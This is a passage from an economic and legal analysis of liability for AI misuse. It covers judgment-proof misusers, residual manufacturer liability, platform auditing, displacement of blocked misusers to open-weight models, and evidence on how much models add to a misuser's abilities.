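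Mistakes about what victims should do can also change what the companies do. Suppose that, under strict developer liability, the court wrongly requires households to call back. They comply, and the harm that gets past the consent check falls from $5 million to $3.5 million. Vetting would now save the developer only $1.4 million, which is less than it costs, so the deal with the deployer falls through. The total cost is $6.5 million, $1 million more than if the court had required nothing of households.

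Companies often don't know how much care a court will require. The survey *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010) cites work by Craswell and Calfee showing that an uncertain standard makes negligence resemble strict liability, since even a careful company may have to pay. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* adds that even small, symmetric errors in applying the Hand formula can substantially distort levels of care. A company close to the legal standard has good reason to exceed it, because a little more care might save it from paying the whole loss. An AI company can do this by refusing more requests, but its honest users would bear much of the cost.

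### Activity levels

Care is how safely someone does a risky thing, and the activity level is how much of it they do. Shavell's 1980 article showed that negligence and strict liability affect activity levels differently even when courts make no mistakes. Under negligence, careful drivers don't pay for the pedestrians they still hit, so they ignore that risk when deciding whether to take another trip, and they drive too much. Under strict liability with a contributory-negligence defence, drivers pay for these accidents and cut back on unnecessary trips, but careful pedestrians know they will be compensated, so they walk too much in dangerous places.

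Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on care and harm gets both activity levels right. Drivers and pedestrians would each have to bear the whole loss from an accident to drive and walk the right amount, but a payment from one to the other can't leave both bearing all of it. *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm* (Li, Faure and Havu, 2022) cites *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) for the point that sharing the loss doesn't produce an optimal outcome either. Other tools can get both levels right. For example, injurers could pay the state for the harm they cause while victims bear their own losses, though this would be hard to defend to the victims.

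When the injurer is a business and the victims are strangers, the activity level is the quantity the business sells. In the voice-clone example, households bear $3 million of harm under negligence. If customers make 10 million clones a year, the price of each clone leaves out 30 cents of harm, and people will make some clones that are worth less to them than the full cost. Strict liability would add the 30 cents to the price.

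This argument for strict liability is weaker when misuse is deliberate. Shavell assumes that harm rises in proportion to activity, which is reasonable for driving, where every mile carries some risk. But an audiobook narrator who makes another clone of her own voice doesn't endanger anyone, and a fraudster hoping for $5,000 won't be deterred by 30 cents, so a higher price would mostly reduce honest use. The argument is stronger for decisions that affect misusers in particular, such as whether to offer free anonymous accounts or release a cloning feature at all. Courts may find it hard to judge whether a company took due care in making these decisions, but a strictly liable company would have to weigh them for itself.

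Victims' activity includes answering calls from unknown numbers and posting videos in which they speak. Under a negligence rule, they have a financial reason to do less of both, and strict liability removes that reason. Getting people to stop posting videos of their children is a doubtful goal, so controlling the companies' activity is probably more important.

### Models of AI accidents

Economists have recently applied this framework to AI, mostly to medical systems and robots. In *Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions*, Chopard and Musy (2025) model an AI producer and a physician who uses the AI, both of whom can take care. They find that care is efficient if the producer faces strict liability and the physician faces fault-based liability, or if the physician bears all the liability. The second result may not carry over to voice cloning, where the user is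 often the criminal.

Li and colleagues argue for a similar division without building a new formal model. They favour strict liability for developers, who know things about their systems that courts and victims can't easily find out, but would limit it to risks that were predictable given the state of the art. For most operators they favour fault-based liability, with strict liability for especially dangerous uses.

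In *Liability for robots II*, Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) present the model closest to this report's problem. It has three parties: a robot's manufacturer, its human operator and a third person whom it injures. The manufacturer invests in research that makes every robot safer, while the operator and the victim choose how careful to be and how much to expose themselves to the risk. Guerra, Parisi and Pi propose "manufacturer residual liability", under which a negligent operator or victim bears the loss, and the manufacturer pays if both were careful. "Residual" refers to harm that occurs despite everyone's care, not to damages that a wrongdoer cannot pay.

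They find that the rule gives operators and victims the right incentives for care and manufacturers the right incentives for research. Making the manufacturer pay for the remaining accidents is useful because courts can't easily tell how much research it should have done. But careful operators pay nothing for accidents, so they use their robots too much. A manufacturer can correct this by charging for each use, if it can measure use. AI companies that charge by the request already do, although a fee on every request would fall on honest users as well as fraudsters.

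Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, is more sceptical of general answers. He finds that the best rule for medical AI could be no liability, strict liability, negligence or one of several other arrangements, depending on the conditions. He also studies how developers can design the records on which their future liability depends. The same problem could arise with misuse, because a company that a victim accuses of poor vetting may itself have chosen which logs to keep.

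All these models deal with accidents. When Guerra and colleagues write of an operator's "misuse", they mean mistakes such as using a medical robot on the wrong patient, and they expect the threat of damages to make the operator more careful. This assumption matters a great deal in the Martinez call. Under their rule, the caller would be the operator and, because he was plainly at fault, he would owe all the damages and the manufacturer none. Del Mastro would have a valid claim, but only against the caller, whom nobody can find.

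## When the misuser cannot be made to pay

Damages deter only people who have something to lose and whom a court can reach. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how injurers behave when they are judgment-proof, meaning they can't pay everything they owe. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because he can't lose more than he has.

A person can be judgment-proof without being poor. Families of the children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School won more than $1.4 billion from the broadcaster Alex Jones, who had called the massacre a hoax. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, note that Jones reportedly offered them $5.5 million a year for ten years, about 4% of the award.

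In Shavell's model, people with limited assets do risky things too often and take too little care when they do them. Suppose a $2,000 precaution would cut the chance of a $100,000 loss from 10% to 5%. It is worth taking, since it prevents $5,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, a man with $30,000 would skip it, because it saves him only 5% of his assets, or $1,500. Under negligence, he would take it, because doing so frees him from liability and saves him 10% of his assets, or $3,000. Negligence therefore gives people with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care, although in this example it also fails if they have less than $20,000. This advantage does not extend to deliberate misuse such as fraud, because a fraudster cannot escape liability by taking care.

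Shavell considered several remedies, most of which suit accidents better than crimes. The law can make people buy liability insurance, as most American states do with drivers, but insurers are unlikely to cover fraud knowingly. It can also require people to have a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such a rule may keep out people with few assets. Applied to voice cloning, it would exclude students but not a well-funded criminal gang. Prison can deter people who have no money, but only if the police can find them. Shavell also suggests extending liability to someone who has assets and can control what the injurer does. With AI misuse, the obvious candidates are the developer and the deployer.

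### Anonymous and foreign misusers

A rich fraudster whom nobody can identify has as little to fear from a lawsuit as a penniless one, and so does a fraudster in a country whose courts won't enforce the judgment. Spier and Van Loo cite a case in which American prosecutors dropped charges against Russian entities because the defendants had "no exposure to meaningful punishment" even if convicted.

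*Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, points out that poverty and anonymity aren't exactly alike. Poverty caps what an injurer pays, whereas a chance of escape reduces the expected payment by a proportion. A man who owns $1,000 and a rich man whom victims can trace one time in five both expect to pay $1,000 for a $5,000 loss. For a $50,000 loss, the poor man still expects to pay $1,000, but the rich man expects to pay $10,000, so he has some reason to limit the damage even when he is hard to trace. In Shavell's model the two problems have the same effect, because the size of the loss is fixed and care changes only its likelihood.

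The remedies differ too. Multiplying damages by five would restore the rich man's incentives but wouldn't change the poor man's. A typical AI fraudster may well be hidden, abroad and short of money, so larger damages against him would probably achieve little.

### Making the manufacturer pay the shortfall

Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, study when a manufacturer should pay for harm that its customers do to strangers, whether by accident or on purpose. Guns are their main example. In their model, competing manufacturers sell a product that injures someone with probability π(*x*, *y*) per unit, where *x* is now the manufacturer's spending on safety and *y* is the user's spending on care. An injury costs the victim *d*. If a unit is worth *v* to its buyer, its net value to society is

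*v* − *x* − *y* − π(*x*, *y*)*d*

The law makes the user pay *d*<sub>u</sub> of the damage, which can't exceed his assets, and makes the manufacturer pay *d*<sub>m</sub>. Competition pushes the price down to the manufacturer's costs, which are *x* + π*d*<sub>m</sub> if nothing else costs money. Once he adds his own care and his own liability, the buyer faces a total cost of

*x* + *y* + π(*x*, *y*)(*d*<sub>u</sub> + *d*<sub>m</sub>)

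If the two payments add up to *d*, the buyer faces the full cost to society, whoever pays the victim.

Hay and Spier find that only users should be liable when they can pay for all the harm they cause. Users then take the right amount of care. They also want the right safety features, because a safer product reduces their liability, and they buy the product only if it is worth its full cost. Shifting some of the liability to the manufacturer would only make users less careful.

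Suppose that users are all alike but can't pay in full. An injury costs $1,000, each user has $300, and a $20 safety feature would cut the chance of injury from 10% to 5%. The feature is worth having because it prevents $50 of expected harm. If only the user is liable, the feature saves him 5% of $300, or $15, so he won't pay $20 for it and manufacturers leave it out. If the manufacturer must pay the other $700, the feature also saves the manufacturer $35. Leaving aside the cost of making the product, the buyer's total cost is then $70 with the feature and $100 without it, so competing manufacturers include it.

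Hay and Spier call this rule residual-manufacturer liability, and they prove that it is the best strict liability rule when users are alike and have limited assets. "Residual" here refers to damages the user can't pay, while Guerra and colleagues used the word in a different sense. The user pays first, up to everything he has, because that gives him some reason to be careful. He still takes too little care, but the manufacturer chooses the right safety features and the product's price reflects the remaining harm. In the Martinez case, where the family has so far collected nothing from the caller, he would owe the whole loss and the maker of his tool would owe whatever they couldn't collect from him.

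### When users differ

The rule can backfire when some users are much more harmful than others. In Hay and Spier's example, a product costs $10 to make. Of its potential buyers, 99% are harmless and value it at $12.99, while 1% cause $300 of harm each and value it at $310.01. The harmful buyers can't pay any damages, and the manufacturer can't tell who they are.

If only users are liable, the price is $10 and everyone buys. Under residual liability, the manufacturer expects to pay 1% of $300, or $3, for each unit, so it must charge $13. The harmless buyers won't pay that much, so they stop buying. Every remaining buyer causes $300 of harm, so the price rises to $310, which these buyers still pay.

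For every 100 potential buyers, the results are as follows. The last column leaves out whatever the harmful buyer gains from using the product.

| Outcome | Price | Who buys | Net value | Net value without the harmful buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-only liability | $10 | Everyone | $296.02 | −$13.99 |
| Residual liability | $310 | The harmful buyer | $0.01 | −$310 |
| Product withdrawn | None | Nobody | $0 | $0 |

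Hay and Spier count the harmful buyer's $310.01 as a benefit to society, though they admit that this treatment of a criminal's gain is debatable. If his gain is not counted, selling the product at $10 does slightly more harm than good, and it would be best to withdraw it. Residual liability is still the worst outcome, because it drives away only the people who did no harm.

In general, residual liability adds the average buyer's harm to the price, whereas the ideal addition is the harm done by marginal buyers, meaning those who would leave if the price rose slightly. In the example, marginal buyers are all harmless, so the ideal addition is zero. If harmful buyers are more price-sensitive than harmless ones, residual liability is better than user-only liability, because a higher price mostly drives away the people who cause harm. If they are less price-sensitive, it can be better or worse.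 Residual liability does relatively badly when a few buyers cause most of the harm, which is probably the pattern with AI misuse.

Residual liability also causes a problem when buyers differ in wealth. The manufacturer has to pay for the harm insolvent buyers do, so it would like to charge them more, but they can pretend to be solvent. Hay and Spier show that manufacturers respond by selling solvent buyers an excessively safe product, which insolvent buyers don't think is worth the money. An AI company might sell hospitals a model with too many restrictions for the same reason. That seems a smaller danger, though, because the company can check a hospital's finances more easily than a gun maker can check a stranger's.

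Courts could correct the price by making the manufacturer pay only a fraction of the shortfall, or governments could tax the product instead. Either approach would require knowing how each group of buyers responds to prices. A tax also gives the manufacturer no reason to make its product safer.

### Prices and free access in AI

Whether harmful AI users are less price-sensitive than honest ones depends on the misuse. Fraudsters probably are, since a higher subscription fee is trivial next to what they hope to steal. But a spammer who earns a fraction of a cent per message could be very sensitive to the price of each one, and a teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate may not be willing to pay at all. Having to pay may also deter people because a payment can identify them, although a professional criminal can use a stolen card. Residual liability therefore looks riskier for fraud than for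 spam or casual harassment.

Whether harmless customers would leave also depends on how far prices would rise. In the earlier example of a voice-cloning service with 100,000 subscribers and $500,000 of fraud a year, full liability would add at most $5 a year to a subscription. Few narrators would give up a useful tool over that. In Hay and Spier's example, harmless buyers leave because they value the product at only $2.99 more than it costs to make. All of them would have stayed if they had valued it at two cents more. A price spiral is more likely for a specialised tool whose few customers include many misusers, such as an app that puts real people's faces into explicit images, and losing that market might do little harm.

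Many people use AI systems for free, which doesn't fit a model where liability works partly through the price. *Platform Liability Rules* (Hua and Spier, 2023) studies platforms that earn money from advertising or data as well as from their users. When a larger audience is valuable enough, the platform charges users nothing. In that case, if the victims are bystanders, strict liability and negligence lead to the same number of users. If the platform charges, negligence leads to more users than strict liability does. While access stays free, it may therefore protect honest users from Hay and Spier's price spiral. But suppose a free user brings in $4 a year and causes an average of $5 of harm. A fully liable company would lose $1 on each user, so it might start charging, and casual honest users would probably leave first.

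Open-weight models are a harder case. The developer usually has no price to raise, doesn't know who the users are and loses control of the model on release, so liability would mainly affect whether it releases the model at all. Suppose a release would be worth $20 million to honest users and $1 million to the developer, and misusers would cause $10 million of harm that they can't pay for. Under full residual liability, the developer wouldn't release the model, and society would forgo a net benefit of $11 million. Without liability, the developer would release it, but it would also do so if the harm were $30 million and the release left society $9 million worse off.

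A company that hosts its own model can partly tell its customers apart and partly control what they do after the sale. Suppose the manufacturer in Hay and Spier's example could spend $1 per applicant on screening that blocks 60% of harmful buyers and no harmless ones. Its expected liability would fall from $3 per customer to about $1.20, and the price would be about $12.21, which the harmless buyers would still pay. Even excluding the harmful buyers' gains, the product's benefits would now exceed its cost to society by $72 per 100 applicants. Residual liability would also give the company a reason to pay for the screening, which user-only liability doesn't when the harmful users have no money. How much monitoring costs and how much misuse it catches are empirical questions, and real screening also turns away some honest people.

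### Platforms that can audit

In *Holding Platforms Liable*, Hua and Spier (2025) model a platform that connects firms, which pay a fee for each interaction, with users, who join free. Harmful firms gain more from each interaction than safe firms do, but the harm they cause exceeds their gain. The platform can raise its fee, and it can also audit firms and block the harmful ones it detects. A hosted AI model is similar if its account holders are treated as the firms and their potential victims as the users. Hua and Spier say that their main analysis would be the same if the victims were bystanders rather than users.

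Suppose an interaction is worth $20 to a safe firm and $60 to a harmful one. Safe firms cause no harm, while each harmful firm has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 in harm, so its expected harm is $100. If courts can't collect anything from harmful firms, the platform can't use a higher fee to screen them out, because safe firms leave once the fee exceeds $20 and harmful firms stay until it exceeds $60. The platform therefore charges $20. If it isn't liable for the harm, it doesn't audit firms, because it would lose the fee from every harmful firm it blocked.

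If the platform is liable for the full $1,000, it loses an expected $80 on each harmful interaction, which is $100 in damages less the $20 fee. Hua and Spier find that this leads it to audit too much. By their reckoning, society loses only $40, because the harmful firm's $60 gain offsets part of the harm. If the platform owed $600 instead, it too would lose $40 and would audit the right amount. In general, the best level of platform liability in this situation is

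*d* − *w* − (1 − θ<sub>s</sub>/θ<sub>h</sub>)(*ŵ* − *w*)

where *d* is the harm, *w* is what courts can collect from a firm, and θ<sub>s</sub> and θ<sub>h</sub> are the chances that safe and harmful firms cause harm. The threshold *ŵ* is the amount courts would have to collect for an interaction to be worth the same to both kinds of firm, which is $400 here.

This argument for less than full liability depends on counting the harmful firm's gain as a benefit to society. That is reasonable for a careless seller of useful goods but not for a fraudster. If the gain isn't counted, society loses the full $100, and even a platform that owes the whole $1,000 loses only $80. Full liability then doesn't lead to too much auditing.

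A platform can use its price to keep harmful firms out once courts can collect more than $400. If courts can collect $410, an interaction is worth $19 to a harmful firm and $20 to a safe one, so a $20 fee would deter only the harmful firms. But if one firm in ten is harmful, a platform without liability would charge $19 and admit everyone, because it would earn $190 from every ten firms instead of $180. Making the platform liable for the remaining $590 would lead it to charge $20 instead. If courts can collect $420 or more, the platform would keep harmful firms out even without liability.

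Partial liability, or none, can also be best when the victims are customers who choose which firms to deal with, as on a shopping site. If buyers understand the risks and can see how well the platform audits, they pay less for risky goods, so the platform already has a reason to remove harmful sellers. Some liability is still useful if buyers overlook part of the harm or can't see the auditing. This exception rarely applies to AI misuse because the victims usually aren't the AI company's customers.

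Mistaken blocks are a better reason to limit liability than Hua and Spier suggest. They find that if audits sometimes block safe firms, platform liability should be the same or higher, because the lost fees make the platform reluctant to audit. But in their model, when harmful firms can't be priced out, the platform charges safe firms everything an interaction is worth to them, so it bears the whole loss from a mistaken block. AI companies usually charge less than their tools are worth to users, so users bear part of the loss. If a narrator pays $20 a month for a tool worth $200 to her, wrongly closing her account costs the company $20 and her $180. A company facing heavy liability might therefore close too many accounts.

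### The case against broad immunity

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 instead protects online platforms from liability for most of what their users post. Spier and Van Loo argue that economics doesn't justify such broad protection, which in effect sets damages at zero for every kind of harm. Kathryn Spier also helped develop the models of residual liability above, so the article's agreement with them isn't independent support.

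Spier and Van Loo argue that platforms have too little reason to protect bystanders. A platform may lose money when its own users feel unsafe, but it loses little when its users hurt someone else, and it may earn money from the attention. One of their examples is GirlsDoPorn, a company that lied to young women about where it would publish explicit videos of them and then posted the videos on Pornhub. Twenty-two women won $12.8 million, but the company had moved money offshore and went bankrupt. Its channel had more than 600 million views, and Pornhub left videos up after victims asked it to remove them. Spier and Van Loo think that Pornhub should owe what GirlsDoPorn can't pay. The case is unusually favourable to their argument because Pornhub had received specific complaints, whereas an AI company often has to judge a request before anyone has complained.

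The main objection is that liability would make platforms remove lawful material and abandon useful services. After Congress removed part of platforms' immunity for sex trafficking in 2018, some took down all related sexual content, including legal content, and critics said this pushed sex workers into more dangerous ways of finding clients. Spier and Van Loo reply that the law can reduce the problem by making platforms liable only for negligence, or only after a victim has notified them, and by giving users a right to appeal.

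They also propose basing damages on net harm. In their example, a post is worth 15 to users, earns the platform 30 and does 40 of harm to others. Its benefits total 45, so it is worth keeping, but a platform that owed 40 would remove it. If the platform owed 25, the harm minus the benefit to users, it would keep the post. The same rule would lead to the right decision in both open-weight cases above. With $10 million of harm and $20 million of benefit to honest users, the developer would owe nothing and would release the model. With $30 million of harm, it would owe $10 million and wouldn't release it. But a court would have to estimate what the model is worth to everyone who might download it, and the victims wouldn't receive full compensation.

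Spier and Van Loo find mixed evidence on whether liability discourages innovation. Viscusi and Moore found that manufacturers facing greater liability spent more on research when the risk was low or moderate, and less when it was high. Galasso and Luo found fewer new medical device patents where the law capped damages for pain and suffering, which suggests that liability can encourage invention. Both studies concern physical products or medicine, so they are weak evidence about AI, but they count against the idea that any liability at all stops innovation.

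The objection about legal costs is harder to answer. Spier and Van Loo report estimates that victims typically receive less than half of what defendants pay in tort cases. Many scams involve a few thousand dollars, and suing over each one could easily cost more than the loss. Where individual claims aren't practical, Spier and Van Loo suggest class actions or enforcement by a public agency.

Another worry is that liability favours big companies. Spier and Van Loo respond by citing a study by Ringleb and Wiggins, which found that rising liability risk between 1967 and 1980 led to roughly 20% more small corporations in the United States, many of them entering hazardous industries. But a small firm doing hazardous work may be unable to pay for a large accident, so the judgment-proof problem could move from the user to the manufacturer. The same could happen if liability moved risky AI services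 into small companies with few assets, and even a large developer could be liable for more than it owns.

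## When a blocked misuser can turn to another model

Making a company pay damages that a misuser can't is a useful deterrent only if the company could have prevented the harm. Suppose a voice-cloning service runs a check and turns a fraudster away, but he makes the same call with another tool. The check has cost money, and the victim is no better off. This switch is called displacement. The term also covers a deterred attacker's move to another victim, but that depends on what potential victims do. Displacement makes precautions less valuable and gives careless companies a defence in court.

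### Enabling torts

An enabling tort is the civil wrong of making someone else's wrongdoing possible or easier. The law professor Robert Rabin coined the phrase in a 1999 essay. *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) describes one of the cases he relied on. A Vermont woman gave her grandnephew money for a car, although she knew he abused drugs or alcohol, had no licence and had failed several driving tests. He drove recklessly and injured his passenger, and the state's supreme court let the passenger sue both the great-aunt and the car dealer.

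Goldberg and Zipursky argue that such cases are exceptions. Courts have rejected claims against a fertiliser manufacturer whose product terrorists could turn into a bomb, and against phone makers whose customers drove carelessly. When Goldberg and Zipursky wrote, no state's highest court had shown any interest in making gun manufacturers pay shooting victims for careless marketing, and Congress had restricted such claims in 2005.

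Courts hold people liable for letting someone use their car or gun when they know that person is unfit to use it. But this liability usually depends on the owner's continuing control, and most states that have considered the question don't extend it to outright sales. A company that hosts a model keeps control of it, like an owner who lends a car, but an open-weight developer has given up that control.

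### Geistfeld's argument about guns

Rabin justified enabling torts by a "deterrence gap", meaning that neither criminal penalties nor damages effectively deter the actual wrongdoer. In *Tort Law and Criminal Behavior (Guns)*, Geistfeld (2001) accepts this reasoning but argues that negligence law often can't close the gap.

Suppose a dealer ignores the registration laws and sells a pistol to a criminal, who shoots someone during a robbery. The dealer had a duty to be careful because some people predictably commit crimes when they expect to get away with them. But the victim must also prove that the dealer's carelessness caused the injury. A court tests this by imagining that the dealer obeyed the law and everything else stayed the same, including the criminal's wish for a gun. Americans owned more than 200 million guns, and private sales were largely unregulated, so the criminal would probably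 have found another gun and used it in a robbery. He might have shot a different person, but Geistfeld argues that causation requires that obeying the law would have reduced the risk, not just shifted it from one person to another.

The assumption that criminals pursue their interests rationally creates the dealer's duty but also defeats the claim, so the dealer isn't liable. Dealers who care only about profit therefore have little reason to be careful. One dealer had sold a fifth of the traced guns used in Baltimore crimes over ten years and was still in business.

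A California court reasoned this way in 1988, when it rejected a claim against someone who had given away a car because the plaintiff had no evidence that the driver couldn't have got one elsewhere. A victim may still win with evidence about the particular criminal. Geistfeld mentions an ex-convict who had no money, paid for a gun with a worthless cheque and shot three people the next day. He probably couldn't have armed himself any other way.

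The argument describes what plaintiffs can prove much better than it shows that care is useless. Geistfeld concedes that careful selling would make guns more expensive for criminals, but expects most who want one to get it anyway. That is enough to defeat a claim, because a plaintiff normally has to show that the seller's carelessness more likely than not caused the injury. But if 60% of criminals would find another gun, careful selling would still prevent 40% of the shootings, even though no victim could win without evidence about her own attacker.

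Geistfeld's remedy is strict liability. A manufacturer would pay whenever a criminal misused one of its guns, so the victim wouldn't have to show what more careful selling would have achieved. Courts have refused to apply strict liability to gun sales because they ask whether an activity would be highly dangerous even if everyone took reasonable care. If everyone did, there would be no gun crime. Geistfeld points out that this assumption contradicts the premise of enabling torts. He would ask how dangerous the activity is given the care people actually take under negligence law.

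Geistfeld would probably still exempt handguns from strict liability, because it would raise their price for law-abiding people who want them for self-defence. Tort law already favours that interest: someone who reasonably defends himself and accidentally shoots a bystander doesn't have to pay damages. But that rule is weak support for protecting the price of every handgun, and Geistfeld admits that his reasoning may not survive further scrutiny. The exception would do little for voice-cloning companies, because tort law doesn't give audiobook narration priority over other people's safety. A company that sells AI for finding flaws in its customers' own software would have a better claim to it.

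### When each company's care is futile

Suppose five companies offer equally good voice-cloning services, no other tools exist, and fraudsters use each service for $2 million of scams a year. Each company could add a consent check for $200,000. Half of the fraudsters can fake consent.

If one company adds the check, the fraudsters it blocks move to the other four services, and the harm stays at $10 million. If all five add it, the harm falls to $5 million at a cost of $1 million. Displacement therefore makes the checks complements, because four of them don't reduce the harm unless the fifth company adds one too.

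As long as its rivals have no checks, each company can truthfully say that its own check would prevent nothing. A court could still find all five companies negligent by judging each as if the others took due care, but this would decide only whether each was careless. Geistfeld's test of causation changes only the defendant's conduct and leaves its rivals without checks, so none of the five would have to pay even if all were careless.

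Under strict liability, a company would have to pay for every scam made with its service. Spending $200,000 on the check would then save it at least $1 million in damages whatever its rivals did, so each company would have a reason to run the check.

Courts could also keep the negligence standard and relax the proof of causation. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, shows that courts often do this when the usual rules would shut out a whole class of plausible claims. In a 1998 case, Guido Calabresi, by then a judge, ruled that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may find that the act caused it. Under this rule, the missing consent check would itself be evidence of causation. Geistfeld doubts that courts should relax the proof here. Courts can presume that a customer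 would have heeded a warning the manufacturer left out, but a similar presumption would be that a determined criminal would have found another weapon.

Another precedent is market-share liability, which California's supreme court allowed in a case about DES, a drug that harmed the daughters of women who took it while pregnant. The daughters couldn't prove which company had made their mothers' pills, so manufacturers could be held liable in proportion to their sales. This would help a fraud victim who doesn't know which service cloned the voice used against them. But it wouldn't settle whether the fraud would have happened anyway. That doubt didn't arise with DES because the drug itself caused the injuries.

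To test for displacement, a court would do better to ask what would have happened if every company that fell short had taken due care. All five companies would then be causes of the scams that a universal check would have stopped. The court should assume that any tool nobody can now withdraw, such as an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, would still have been available. If that tool would have served the fraudster just as well, the companies have a good defence. But a company shouldn't be able to rely on an alternative that it carelessly released itself. Geistfeld similarly observes that gun manufacturers have an incentive to supply the unregulated market that protects them from liability.

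The main objection to an industry-wide test is that a company might pay for harm it couldn't have prevented alone. Goldberg and Zipursky would probably share this objection, since they see a tort as a wrong that a particular defendant does to a particular victim. But under the company-by-company test, each of five careless companies can avoid liability because a blocked misuser could have turned to another's model, and the victims bear $5 million of harm that could have been prevented cheaply.

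### Adding displacement to the voice-clone example

In the earlier example of $10 million a year in scams, the consent check cost $1 million and stopped 50%, vetting cost $1.5 million and stopped 40%, and call-backs cost $2 million and stopped 30%. Suppose that when either company blocks a misuser, the misuser switches to an open-weight tool with probability *s* and does just as well with it.

The consent check then stops only 50% × (1 − *s*) of the scams, and vetting stops 40% × (1 − *s*). Together they stop 70% × (1 − *s*), because someone who switches escapes both. Calling back works as well as before, because a suspicious parent can do it whichever model produced the voice. The table gives the total cost of precautions and remaining harm.

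| Who acts | *s* = 0 | *s* = 50% | *s* = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| Developer | $6m | $8.5m | $10m |
| Deployer | $7.5m | $9.5m | $10.7m |
| Households | $9m | $9m | $9m |
| Developer and deployer | **$5.5m** | $9m | $11.1m |
| Developer and households | $6.5m | **$8.25m** | $9.3m |
| Deployer and households | $7.7m | $9.1m | $9.94m |
| All three | $6.6m | $9.05m | $10.52m |
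| Cheapest | Developer and deployer | Developer and households | **Households, $9m** |

As *s* rises, vetting is the first precaution to stop being worthwhile. It costs $1.5 million and, with the consent check already in place, prevents another $2 million of harm if nobody switches. Once *s* passes 25%, vetting prevents less harm than it costs, so the developer should act alone until *s* reaches 33%. Between 33% and about 71%, households should act too. Above about 71%, the consent check is no longer worth its cost, so households should act alone.

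The lowest possible total rises from $5.5 million to $9 million as *s* rises from zero to 80%. This increase is a cost of having the open-weight tool available, to be weighed against the tool's value to honest users. Any safeguard that keeps working after the tool is downloaded would reduce that cost.

Liability rules can err in either direction here. Suppose *s* is 60% and a victim proves that the consent check would have blocked her caller. The developer still escapes liability, because the caller would more likely than not have switched to another model, and the same is true in every such case. Yet the check costs $1 million and would prevent $2 million of harm if households did nothing, or $1.4 million if they called back.

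One solution is to award damages in proportion to the probability of causation, as Aaron Twerski and Anthony Sebok proposed for gun cases. If the developer paid 40% of the $5 million lost to callers whom the check would have blocked, it would owe $2 million, which is the harm it could have prevented. But the court would have to estimate *s*.

Strict liability has the opposite fault. At *s* = 80%, if households do nothing, the check would save a strictly liable developer $5 million in damages but prevent only $1 million of harm. The other $4 million of harm would still occur, through the open-weight tool. Strict liability works well when misusers can switch only among liable companies, but it can cause waste when they can switch to a tool outside that group.

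It may also encourage companies to release models openly. Ramakrishnan points out that no company logs the use of a downloaded model, so the victim of an attack made with one may be unable to prove which model the attacker used. An open-weight developer could therefore avoid paying damages under either rule. Under negligence, though, releasing the model without good reason might itself count as careless, which gives the developer some reason not to release it.

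### What models add to a misuser's abilities

Displacement depends partly on how much a misuser loses when a company turns him away. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI models helped 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked in a laboratory on tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use leading AI models and the internet, while the other half had only the internet.

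Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. It also tended to get further through each task. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

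On these figures, a novice blocked from every AI model in mid-2025 would have lost fairly little, and one who could switch to a rival model would have lost even less. But so few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so a sizeable effect is still possible. Models have also improved a great deal since then. The trial didn't test skilled users or require participants to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. It also didn't test whether safeguards work, because the companies' safety classifiers were off.

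By contrast, for at least one hacking skill, a misuser who couldn't get Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had no equally good alternative. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations in April 2026 so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well models exploit known flaws. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. In one simulated network attack, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, while every other model tested failed each time.

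The gain in finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 organisations reported 262% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. For the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI also cites a startup's claim that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. All this evidence comes from benchmarks and from people defending their own software, so it doesn't show how many real attacks the restriction prevented or what the attackers did instead.

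### How soon open-weight models catch up

Even when a closed model has no equal, its lead may not last long. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives a similar figure, 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured the lag on 3 December as 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo.

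The lag in hacking ability seems somewhat longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on their index in October, six to seven months behind. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimates the lag at four to seven months.

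These figures may overstate the capabilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Benchmark scores also don't measure whether a particular misuser could find, install and run the model, or would bother to try.

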